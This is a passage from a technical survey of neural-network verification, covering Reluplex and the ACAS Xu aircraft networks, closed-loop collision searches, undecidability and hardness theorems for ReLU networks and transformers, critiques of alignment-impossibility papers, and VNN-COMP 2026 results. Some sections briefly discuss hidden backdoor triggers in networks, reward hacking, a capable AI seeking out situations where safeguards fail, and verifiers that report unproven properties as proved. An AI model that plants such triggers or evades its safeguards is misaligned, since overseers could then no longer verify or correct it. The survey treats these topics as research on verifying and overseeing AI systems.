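Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property, and if it can rule out every such input, the property holds. It represents each unit by two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, so the weighted sums become linear equations that a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can solve. Reluplex temporarily lets a unit's two variables disagree with the ReLU function and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits on a unit, treating its active and inactive states as separate cases, only after repairing that unit five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

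Reluplex answered all eight simple questions in a comparison with a four-hour limit per question, and none of the five general-purpose solvers answered more than three. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

Reluplex took much longer on the ten properties. The table compares its results with those in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual competition that reused the networks. The times are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

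| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Time | Best tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours | Proved for all 45 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours | Proved for 2, refuted for 34 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours | Proved for 42 |
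| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear" | Proved for 42 networks | 3 hours | Proved for 42 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – | Refuted |
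| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours | Refuted |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | Proved for 1 network | 6 hours | Proved |

The competition allowed 116 seconds per question and included some combinations of network and property that Katz and colleagues had left out, for a total of 186 questions. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 refutations. Vibecheck, one of the three, took 8.4 seconds on property 6, and α,β-CROWN, another, refuted property 7 in 0.37 seconds. Both use linear relaxation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors, so faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

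When a verifier times out on a property, the property may be false rather than just hard to prove. The 2017 attempt to verify property 7 timed out, and a counterexample was later found.

Katz and colleagues decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was therefore too strict. The counterexample to property 8, however, was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

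Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that the network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input. They tried five inputs on one network, each at five distances. For three inputs, they proved that the advisory never changed within the largest distance, 0.1. For the other two, Reluplex found a change within 0.05 but proved that there was none within 0.025. These results apply only to the five inputs tested, and the distance at which the advisory changes could be quite different for a neighbouring input. Checking robustness for all inputs at once was feasible only for smaller networks.

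Even a finished proof depends on the verifier's arithmetic. Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but the program rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues say that the program does not guarantee soundness. Rounding could explain why the 2017 and 2026 results for property 2 disagree about one network, but so could slight differences between the two test set-ups. Refutations are easier to trust than proofs because anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network.

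### Whole encounters

All ten properties concern a single use of a network. In flight, the system issues a new advisory every second and the drone turns in response, so the networks' next inputs depend partly on their earlier advisories. This feedback makes the controller and its environment a closed loop. Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advisories avoids collisions, and left this to later work.

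Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove this. Their property was that aircraft starting more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, never come within 500 feet horizontally while also lacking vertical separation. The proof had to cover drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200.

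It also needed a verifier's world model, in this case a few equations of motion. Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system:

- the sensors are perfect;
- the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once;
- both aircraft keep a constant speed;
- the intruder flies in a straight line.

They checked for collisions once per second.

Bak and Tran's method rounds each situation to the nearest point on a grid before passing it to a network, so the verifier only has to run the networks on a finite number of inputs and doesn't need to analyse their units. Bak and Tran divided the collisions into 1,267,200 groups, and the verifier works backwards from each one. It computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the positions from which a network would have issued the advisory that led there. It repeats this step until no positions remain, which proves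 that the group is unreachable, or until it reaches a valid starting position. If it reaches a valid starting position, it has found a route to a collision, and Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding, to see whether the collision still happens.

The search found collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one encounter, a slow drone received a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the turn came too late. A longer range might fix this. A second encounter is more worrying because the drone would have been safe with no collision-avoidance system at all. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back. In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's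 direction *θ* jumped from −π to π. Both values mean straight behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

The earlier proofs were correct, but Property 3, which had been proved for 42 networks, gives little protection. In the situations it covers, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other whichever turn the network advises. The property also does not require the turn to be in the right direction. Proving a property of a network's outputs does not establish their effects, which also depend on how the aircraft move and on what the networks advise next.

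The idealised assumptions make this result stronger, because the system failed in some of the easiest conditions it could meet, with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight. The same assumptions would have left a proof of safety open to the objection that real intruders manoeuvre and real sensors are noisy. The result applies only to the prototype networks. Bak and Tran did not test the original table, so it is unclear how many of the faults came from the compression.

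Simulation can find some of these collisions too. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. About one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one in 20 million when altitude changed. In the same-altitude collisions that simulation found, the drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. Designers often judge such systems by whether they reduce near collisions across many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, like the one where the intruder came from behind.

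Bak and Tran did prove that the system is safe in a narrower case, under the same assumptions, when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the networks with the rounding step in front of them, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to install that step in the drone as well. Bak and Tran expect this to make the controller perform slightly worse. The method works for networks of any size because it only has to run them, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

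## Theorems on what cannot be verified in general

The aircraft networks are tiny, and verifying them still took years of work on better tools. Most of the computer science theorems that people often cite as evidence that larger systems will never be verified show that no single procedure gives the right answer for every system in some class. Such a theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular system, so it matters which systems and properties the theorem covers.

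### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts when run on a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never produces a harmful output" is one example, once someone has defined harm formally.

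*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversarial program to explain why no verifier can tell, for every AI program, whether all its outputs are acceptable. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it and only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it. The verifier would be wrong about this program in either case, so it could not be right about every program.

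An ordinary warehouse controller does not contain its own verifier, and nothing in the theorem prevents a proof that it is safe. A verifier can also stay sound by sometimes giving no answer, as Dafny does. A given verifier does fail on some programs. One example, which engineers would have to build deliberately, is a controller that searches for a contradiction in the verifier's axioms and misbehaves if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the controller always behaves well, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the verifier cannot prove this.

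Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build AI systems from parts already proved to comply, using operations that preserve compliance. Their main example is halting. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. Because it halts on every input, a verifier could in principle decide whether it complies by checking all 2^*L* inputs, where *L* is the input length in bits. Melo and colleagues point out that a network that always halts may still fail to comply.

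Other properties may not hold when components are combined. For example, DNA fragments that are each permitted can be harmful once joined. Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter, similar to the gate Ammann describes, that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. This makes the proof trivial, but only because the filter already contains a correct definition of "acceptable", which is the hard part to produce.

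Loops can also undo the guarantee. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of tokens always halts, but an agent that keeps calling the model until a task is done may not. A counter that forces the agent to stop solves this. The paper also proposes a utility function *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), in which the cost *C* of running for time *t* eventually exceeds any reward *R* for reaching state *s*. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the agent maximises *U*.

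Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to physical computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* states, and a large enough verifier could follow it until it halts or repeats a state. Melo and colleagues reply that the verifier would have to be far larger than the machine, and that even one megabit of memory allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. This is a good argument against brute force, but many proofs don't use it. The proof about the absolute-value program needed two cases, however many numbers the machine could store.

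### Turning a logic puzzle into a neural network

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. This result does apply to finite systems. A verifier has to solve this problem when the conditions describe a violation of the specification.

A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Here the solution is a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

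To show that verification is this hard, one translates a known NP-complete problem, SAT, into a network. SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes the unit

ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

The clause fails only if x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, in which case the unit outputs 1. In every other case, at least one of the subtracted terms equals 1, so the sum is at most 0 and the unit outputs 0. Adding the outputs of one such unit per clause gives the number of clauses that fail.

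The inputs of a network can also be fractions, which would make the translation incorrect. If all three variables are 0.5, the sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0, as if the clause were satisfied. To prevent this, the construction adds the term ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) for each variable *x*. This term is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's total output is then zero exactly when every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so the property "the output is always positive" is true if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

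A network with only 600 ReLU units in one layer can encode a SAT puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network that encodes a SAT puzzle this way could solve every SAT puzzle quickly, so no such verifier exists if P ≠ NP.

But the theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks are not built to encode SAT problems. SAT itself is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve instances from chip design with millions of variables. Likewise, the best tools that Ladner and colleagues compared settled every question about the aircraft networks. Larger trained networks could be much harder to verify, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are, so researchers have to find out by running verifiers on them.

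### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each attention layer, every position scores other positions and takes in information from those with high scores. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a verifier can decide if a given transformer accepts any input. Many verification tasks include this question. For example, proving that a transformer accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a value requires proving that it accepts no text that breaks this rule.

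Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is undecidable in general whether a transformer accepts any input. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle with some tile types, rules about which types may be neighbours, and a required first and last tile. No algorithm can decide, for every such puzzle, whether a valid triangular arrangement of some finite size exists. For any puzzle, they construct a four-layer transformer that takes an arrangement as a sequence of tiles. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column, the third compares neighbouring tiles, and the last combines the results. The transformer accepts exactly the valid arrangements, so deciding whether it accepts any input would also decide whether the puzzle has a valid arrangement.

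The proof needs arrangements of unlimited size, so it needs inputs of unlimited length and numbers precise enough to record any position. A transformer with a fixed number of bits per number can distinguish only finitely many situations. If its position codes also repeat at regular intervals, any very long input it accepts contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the result. So if the transformer accepts any input at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and a verifier doesn't need to search beyond that length.

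This proof used hard attention, where each position draws only on the highest-scoring positions. Real language models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax. It showed that transformers can test whether the token counts in an input satisfy a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

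Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied masked attention in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. In masked attention, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, as in most language models. In their version, each position attends to a single other position.

| Transformer | Precision | Input length | Deciding whether it accepts any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention | Unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the input length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
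| Softmax, two attention layers, no position codes | Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Hard attention or softmax, repeating position codes | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Arbitrary position codes | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Masked attention to one position | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| General class that includes the first row | Any | At most *n* tokens | Decidable, NP-complete |

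A problem is in NEXPTIME if its solutions can be checked in exponential time, and in EXPSPACE if it can be solved with exponential memory. The hardest problems in either class have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern for state space models, an alternative to transformers, where fixed precision again makes satisfiability decidable.

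A deployed language model has fixed precision and a maximum input length, so the last row applies to it. The undecidability result and the proof of EXPSPACE-hardness do not apply. That proof uses transformers whose size grows polynomially with *n* but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^*n*) tokens. For *n* = 10, this is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens, which exceeds the maximum input length of any deployed model.

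With a length limit, the problem is NP-complete, like verifying the aircraft networks, but in practice it is much larger. With 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of a million tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as largely out of reach for current tools. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode the huge counters their proof depends on, since such transformers might be easier to verify.

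### Claims that nobody can certify alignment

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast if an AI has to behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. Part of the argument combines Rice's theorem with the NP-completeness of ReLU verification. Agarwal acknowledges that only the NP-completeness result applies to deployed language models.

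A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and for any finite set of tests, there are an aligned and a misaligned system that behave identically on all of them. Agarwal infers that the verifier must give both systems the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. This holds only if the verifier has access only to test results. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that reads the weights can distinguish the two.

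In the paper's running example, a system outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold *θ* and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Agarwal claims that a verifier cannot distinguish *θ* = 0.04 from *θ* = 0.06 without testing an input between the two, but the verifier could read *θ* directly. Agarwal also claims that this barrier would remain if P = NP, but in that case there would be a fast, sound and complete verifier for linear properties of ReLU networks. The argument does hold for evaluators who can only query a model, and for them it amounts to Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

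Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units and tried to prove that its output stays above 0.5 on a square. Interval bounds proved this for 49% of the square but not for larger parts. They failed there because they are loose, not because of a fundamental limit. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide the square into at most 529 pieces, so a complete verifier could easily check them all.

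Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. One of the supporting arguments is a correct hardness proof. It uses a system that acts safely exactly when a logical formula with *m* variables is true. Proving the system safe requires proving the formula true for all 2^*m* inputs, which is as hard as showing that a SAT problem has no solution. If the formula is false for even one input, the error rate is at least 2^−*m*, so the proof also covers any tolerated error rate below that.

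Yao expects society to demand error rates of 10⁻⁹ and places this target in the intractable range. But the proof covers only error rates below 2^−*m*, which includes 10⁻⁹ only if *m* is at most 29, and a computer can try all 2²⁹ inputs, about 540 million. For larger systems, about three billion random tests without a failure would support a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble actual use.

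Yao also argues that safe networks have zero volume in weight space, so training will almost never find one. Yao assigns each network a safety margin that varies continuously with its weights, and calls a network safe if its margin is at least *ε*. Yao then asserts that arbitrarily small changes to the weights can push any safe network's margin below *ε*. This contradicts continuity for a network whose margin is above *ε*, because all networks with sufficiently close weights are also safe, and together they have positive volume. In Yao's simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met a 1% hazard limit, which would be practically impossible if such policies had zero volume.

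Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI will seek out the situations in which safeguards fail. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the hardness theorems are about the worst network a verifier might face, and an agent does not make its weights harder to analyse by looking for unusual situations. Someone could, however, build a network with a hidden trigger. Yao describes a trigger that fires on about half of all inputs, which ten random tests would almost certainly expose. A trigger that fires on a single secret input would be a much more serious obstacle.

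### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on what they want, meaning that their expectations about every objective nearly match with high probability. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the square of the number of participants, even if the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Under further assumptions about how they communicate, the number of bits also grows with the number of world states on which the objectives depend. For participants with limited computing power who learn by sampling, the resources needed to reach agreement can be exponential in the number of states if rare events matter.

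Unlike the undecidability results, these bounds apply to bounded agents and allow for approximate agreement. But they depend on a worst-case choice of objectives, which may differ from state to state without any pattern. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The bounds, however, show only that no method can efficiently prevent it for every possible objective. A simple rule, such as "Keep a minimum distance from every object", can cover an enormous number of states. Nayebi likewise recommends small, structured targets, such as corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown.

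Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it will remain corrigible forever. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, and it requires both that the algorithm handle every agent and that the time be unlimited. For any fixed number of steps, a randomised algorithm can verify safety in polynomial time. Nayebi compares this to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour in exchanges of limited length. He suggests repeating the check at short intervals, much as Dalrymple and colleagues would periodically renew an agent's verification.

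## The 2026 verification competition: what can be verified today

The hardness theorems leave open how well verifiers perform on the networks people actually train. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition that reused the aircraft networks. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track and 245 in a second track.

Each question, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For example, the property might be that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a stated distance of one photograph, and the time limit might be 100 seconds. A tool can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample or give no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

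For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if its counterexample works. A false report that a property holds is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. Under this scoring, answering "proved" without a proof raises a tool's expected score if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or about 94%. It had also won in the two previous years (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

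A tool can settle an instance by showing that the network violates the property. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. On a benchmark (a set of related instances) for traffic-sign recognition, it found counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved the property for any of them.

The 94% also depends heavily on which instances people chose. Nearly a third of the instances concern text classifiers with about 4,000 weights. Proposers must keep each benchmark within a few hours of computing, and the competing teams vote on which benchmarks go into the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting into cases, settled 46% of the instances.

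The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Input values | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same class throughout a box of sentence embeddings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten hand-written properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | The puzzle has no solution | 50 | 50 | 0 |
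| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The logic puzzles are random SAT problems encoded as networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools settled all 100 puzzles, but random puzzles with at most 100 variables are easy for ordinary SAT solvers too.

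### Large networks and small regions

The largest network, VGG16, was one of the easiest to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of its 18 properties in under 30 seconds each, and the other three in 17 to 19 minutes.

Ladner and colleagues write that these properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixels of an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 50,176, so the larger figure must count each pixel's three colour values separately. It is also unclear whether any property covers a whole image. The benchmark dates from 2022, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives a maximum of just over 95,000 values, because the software that read the specifications could not handle more. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gives the figure of 150,528, but the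 benchmark still has its 2022 name. None of these descriptions includes how far each value may change, which matters as much as how many values change.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. If only a few pixels can change slightly, most units cannot change state, so the verifier has few cases to check. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) had already proved VGG16 robust for small sets of inputs.

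The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but much harder to verify. They classify images using the same kind of attention layers as language models. To help the verifiers, their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They correctly classify only about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The property allows each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unsettled after 100 seconds each. Attention multiplies values that depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products tend to be loose. The benchmark leaves out images that a simpler method could verify, so the success rate on typical images would be higher.

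The text classifiers take their input from a language model but are not language models themselves. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A network with 128 hidden units then sorts the embeddings into two classes. One classifier detects users who are asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark defines the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

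A proof of this property covers only the small classifier. A user's rewording might fall outside the box, and no one has proved anything about how Sentence-BERT maps sentences to points. The counterexamples are also of limited use, since a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) list an "embedding proof" as a separate step from the proof about the network. It links the network's numerical inputs to the problem people care about.

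### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. Ordinary training reduces the network's errors on the training images. Certified training also uses interval bounds to compute an upper bound on the errors for all nearby images, and reduces that upper bound. This pushes the weights towards values for which the interval bounds are tight.

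Ladner and colleagues report standard and certified accuracy for six image classifiers trained in this way. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no allowed change would alter the answer. There were 10,000 verification tasks per network, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
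|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Networks trained only for accuracy routinely exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Training for robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, reduces accuracy to 57%, and robustness can be guaranteed for only about 35% of the images. Few companies would accept these results in a product. Training for smaller changes reduces accuracy less, but makes the guarantee less useful.

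Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of machine time. The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one. But if every property that timed out were true, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the normal one 72.62%, so the wide network may be more robust.

For the competition, the organisers used 60 of these tasks and deliberately included many slow or unsolved ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

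### Errors in the verifiers

The organisers recorded 955 wrong answers from Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, 2 from SobolBox, and 1 each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools had none.

These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous because anyone can detect them. Agate's author blames its errors on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The winner's single error came on an instance for which no tool established the answer, so it was presumably an invalid counterexample too.

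The count can also miss false proofs. SobolBox runs a network on many sample inputs and reports a property as proved if those outputs stay well within the limits. Its author describes these results as unsound, yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

ACT's result on the vision transformers is harder to interpret. It reported all 200 properties as proved, in about a second each, and so beat α,β-CROWN on that benchmark. ACT might have a much better method, or it might report properties as proved when it hasn't proved them. We can't tell which from the scores, because the benchmark's creators had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. Brix and colleagues note that Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, was previously unsound on the same benchmark, because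 the optimisation software it relied on sometimes ruled out counterexamples where they were expected to exist.

Rounding causes subtler errors. Networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. With this precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, for which the order makes no difference, so a correct proof about the mathematical network can fail to hold for the program that runs it.

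Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of the reference software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference software also rounds.

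A verifier that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers can still reach useful conclusions, although Hatfield-Dodds argues that this treatment makes them "completely irrelevant". If a network's top-scoring answer leads by a proven margin of 0.1, a total rounding error of a millionth cannot change which answer comes first. A verifier can also widen its bounds to allow for rounding. PyRAT's developers report that their tool, which came third, is sound despite rounding on ordinary processors, but not on graphics processors. Hatfield-Dodds's objection does apply to properties that hold only by a narrow margin and to networks built to exploit rounding.

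Certificates would protect users against bugs in the verifier. At present, the competition's organisers have to trust any proof that a tool reports. For the two-unit network that computes the absolute value, a certificate could consist of the straight lines (*x* + 1)/2 and (−*x* + 1)/2. A checker would confirm that each line lies on or above its unit's graph and that the two lines add up to 1. A certificate for a branch-and-bound proof would need such lines for every part of the region and evidence that the parts cover all of it, so it could become very large. Researchers have worked on such certificates since at least 2022, and Ladner and colleagues hope to make them compulsory in the long term.

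Certificates would be particularly useful for verifiers written by AI. Wehbe and Bak created Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it came second, settling 3,108 instances. They describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that the programmer tells an AI what the code should do and reads little of the result. Vibecheck had no recorded errors. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, it found 39, compared with 45 for α,β-CROWN and 7 for PyRAT. This is a good record, but Vibecheck may still have produced false proofs that no other tool exposed. A small, trusted checker could rule these out without anyone having to read Vibecheck's code.

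### What this means for language models

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection was that even a language model with a few billion weights is far too large to verify usefully. As of late 2026, this objection holds for direct proofs. A language model with three billion weights has about 22 times as many weights as VGG16 and about 40,000 times as many as the vision transformers, which are closer to it in design and which α,β-CROWN often failed to verify.

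Better algorithms might narrow this gap, but choosing which property to verify would still be a problem. Robustness around one photograph is already a narrow guarantee. A comparable result for a language model might be that replacing one word in a prompt with a synonym never changes the next token, which would not show that the answer was true or harmless. Daggitt (2025) writes in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* that existing algorithms can verify linear specifications of small and medium-sized networks. According to the Topos Institute slides, writing the proof by hand with a proof assistant such as Lean would not solve the problem either, because networks are massive and have no meaningful parts to reason about separately.

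The competition's main track included no language models. The NeuralSAT team is developing ZonoGPT (2026), which is intended to bound the values that can occur inside large GPT models. Other recent work certifies properties that can be checked without analyzing the weights.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses the same type of probabilistic logic as the warehouse robot's specification. A language model that samples each token behaves like a Markov process whose states are the texts written so far. Running the model gives the probability of each next token, so a checker can calculate how likely the text is to satisfy a formula. With 100,000 possible tokens, however, there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token texts, so the checker has to limit which continuations it considers. The guarantee applies within those limits, and a result for one prompt does not carry over to others.

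Cryptographers can certify that a model's output was computed correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which does this for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. The proof is about 101 kilobytes. It applies to a version of the model with coarsely rounded numbers, and the method does not yet extend to long outputs. Such proofs don't show whether an output is harmful, but they could help show that a company is running the same model that somebody verified.

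## A taxiing aircraft and a quadrotor: proofs that rely on a learned model

Bak and Tran's proofs about whole aircraft encounters used a few equations of motion as the verifier's world model. A controller that steers by camera needs more than that, because the proof must also cover what the camera will show, and nobody can write a formula for every image of a runway. One option is to train a neural network to generate these images and include it in the verifier's world model. Engineers have done something similar for small drones, replacing the equations of motion with a network that existing verifiers can handle. In both cases, the proof may not hold for the real aircraft if the learned model is inaccurate.

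### From pixels to four inputs

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. (Sydney Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) A camera on the right wing supplies the images, which in this study came from a flight simulator. The controller receives each image as 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. From these it estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error *θ*, in degrees. It then sets the steering angle to

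*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*.

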